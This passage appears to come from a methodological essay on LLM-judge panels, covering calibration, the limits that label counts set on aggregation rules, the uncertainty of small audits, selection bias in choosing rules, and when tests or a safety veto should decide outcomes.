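Li reports that with the correction, called *calibration*, the full panel gave better probabilities than the three or five most accurate judges on all four benchmarks. The size of this advantage is hard to trust. In one test, calibration raised the accuracy of a plain majority vote from 70.4% to 100%, although it only converts the share of votes into a probability. It could hardly do this unless nearly all the correct labels were the same, and in that case it could score perfectly without using the judges' votes. The experiments are therefore weak evidence that inaccurate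 judges help in practice.

Li's conditions for keeping a judge are still sensible. The software should be able to read at least 90% of its verdicts, its errors should follow a pattern that the labels can reveal, and it should contribute something the other judges don't. One Llama judge failed the first condition because the software could read only 54% of its verdicts. Giving a judge a negative weight is also risky, because an update could make it right 70% of the time instead of 30%, and its correct votes would then count against the right answer until someone refits the weights.

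The number of labels limits how complicated the rule can be. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) compared simple weighted rules with a table that has an entry for every combination of verdicts. The simple rules had lower error in 16 of 20 pairings of dataset and number of labels, and in 11 the difference was clearly larger than chance. The table had lower error on artificial data in which the answer depended on six judges jointly, once there were enough labels to cover the combinations of verdicts. A designer with no labels has little basis for using anything beyond a few capable judges and a simple rule. With a few hundred labels, it makes sense to test whether a weaker judge improves the panel, but seldom to model every combination of verdicts.

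### How far to trust a small audit

A log of 100 cases gives only a rough estimate of how often each model is pivotal. A was pivotal 26 times and B 24, but this difference could easily be chance, because it comes only from the 6 cases in which B dissented alone and the 4 in which A did. The difference between A and C is much more convincing, because it comes from the 20 cases in which C dissented alone and the 4 in which A did. C was pivotal in 10% of the logged cases, but its true rate could plausibly be anything from 6% to 17%, and measuring it to within 3 percentage points would take about 400 cases. Rare failures may not appear at all, since a fault that affects 1% of cases has a 37% chance of being absent from a log of 100.

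Labelled cases are even scarcer. If people find that 6 of C's 18 lone rejections were correct, the true share of correct lone rejections could be anywhere from 16% to 56%. The any-reject rule would be a poor choice for most purposes at 16% but easy to defend at 56%, so the designer should collect more of these cases before deciding. Labelling only split votes is an efficient way to compare rules, but accuracy on those cases is not the panel's overall accuracy.

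Without labels, an audit can show which model decides but not which model should. Human annotators may not give a clear answer either. In *AURA-Eval*, all three annotators agreed on 165 of the 243 items, and on only 41 of the 82 about how well an agent had recognised a risk. An auditor can partly make up for missing labels by inserting cases with known answers, such as a correct solution and the same solution with a fault added. These cases show whether a judge can detect the added fault, though real faults may be harder to detect.

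Choosing the rule after seeing the results makes it look better than it is. If ten equally good panels each judged 243 items and made independent errors, the luckiest would on average score about 4 points above its true accuracy. The panels of three in *AURA-Eval* share members, so the effect there is probably smaller, but the best panel led the chosen one by only 3.7 points. Shang and colleagues used the same items to choose the panel and to report its accuracy.

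A designer can avoid this by listing the candidate rules in advance, choosing among them on one part of the data and reporting results on another. Awuni and colleagues divided their 200 prompts into 134 for exploration and 66 for confirmation before the analysis. Zhu and colleagues kept half of their labelled cases for the final test. In their results on LLMBar, a threshold of 0.02 did better on the test cases than the usual 0.005, with 74.4% accuracy and only two calls per case. Anyone who adopts 0.02 for that reason needs new cases to measure how well it works.

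The choice of members can be unstable even when accuracy is stable. When Zhu and colleagues halved the number of labels for LLMBar, accuracy hardly changed, but the new plan and the original shared only about a quarter of their calls. On a test of computer code, the overlap was 8%, and accuracy fell from 99.0% to 96.8%. A judge classified as a specialist in one audit may therefore not be classified as one in the next.

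### When one component should decide

Concentrated influence found in an audit is not necessarily a fault. In Shu's study of code, the tests alone were more accurate than the panel of judges. One problem required a model to count the numbers with *n* digits that start or end with 1. The tests passed its correct formula, 18 × 10^(*n*−2) for *n* above 1, but the judges rejected it by 4 votes to 3, and one of them offered a mistaken derivation. When a program can check an answer, there is little reason to let judges overrule the result.

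If a test suite determines the result, that result is only as reliable as the tests. Auditors have to examine which faults the suite misses, because the judges' verdicts no longer affect the outcome.

A safety veto can be justified when one missed danger does much more harm than several wrongful blocks. It should belong to a named component with a good record on labelled cases, not to any judge that rejects. In Shu's panel, Doubao-Seed-1.6 rejected the most solutions (52.6%) and was the least accurate judge, right 58.5% of the time. The most accurate judge, GLM-5-Turbo, rejected 10.5%. Only 19.6% of the solutions were faulty, but giving every judge a veto would have blocked more than half of all solutions, largely because of rejections by Doubao-Seed-1.6.

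A component with this much influence over the result also needs a rule for when it fails. Replaying logged cases with the component's output removed shows how many results depend on that output and what the system currently does when, for example, the test suite crashes or the safety judge returns no readable output.
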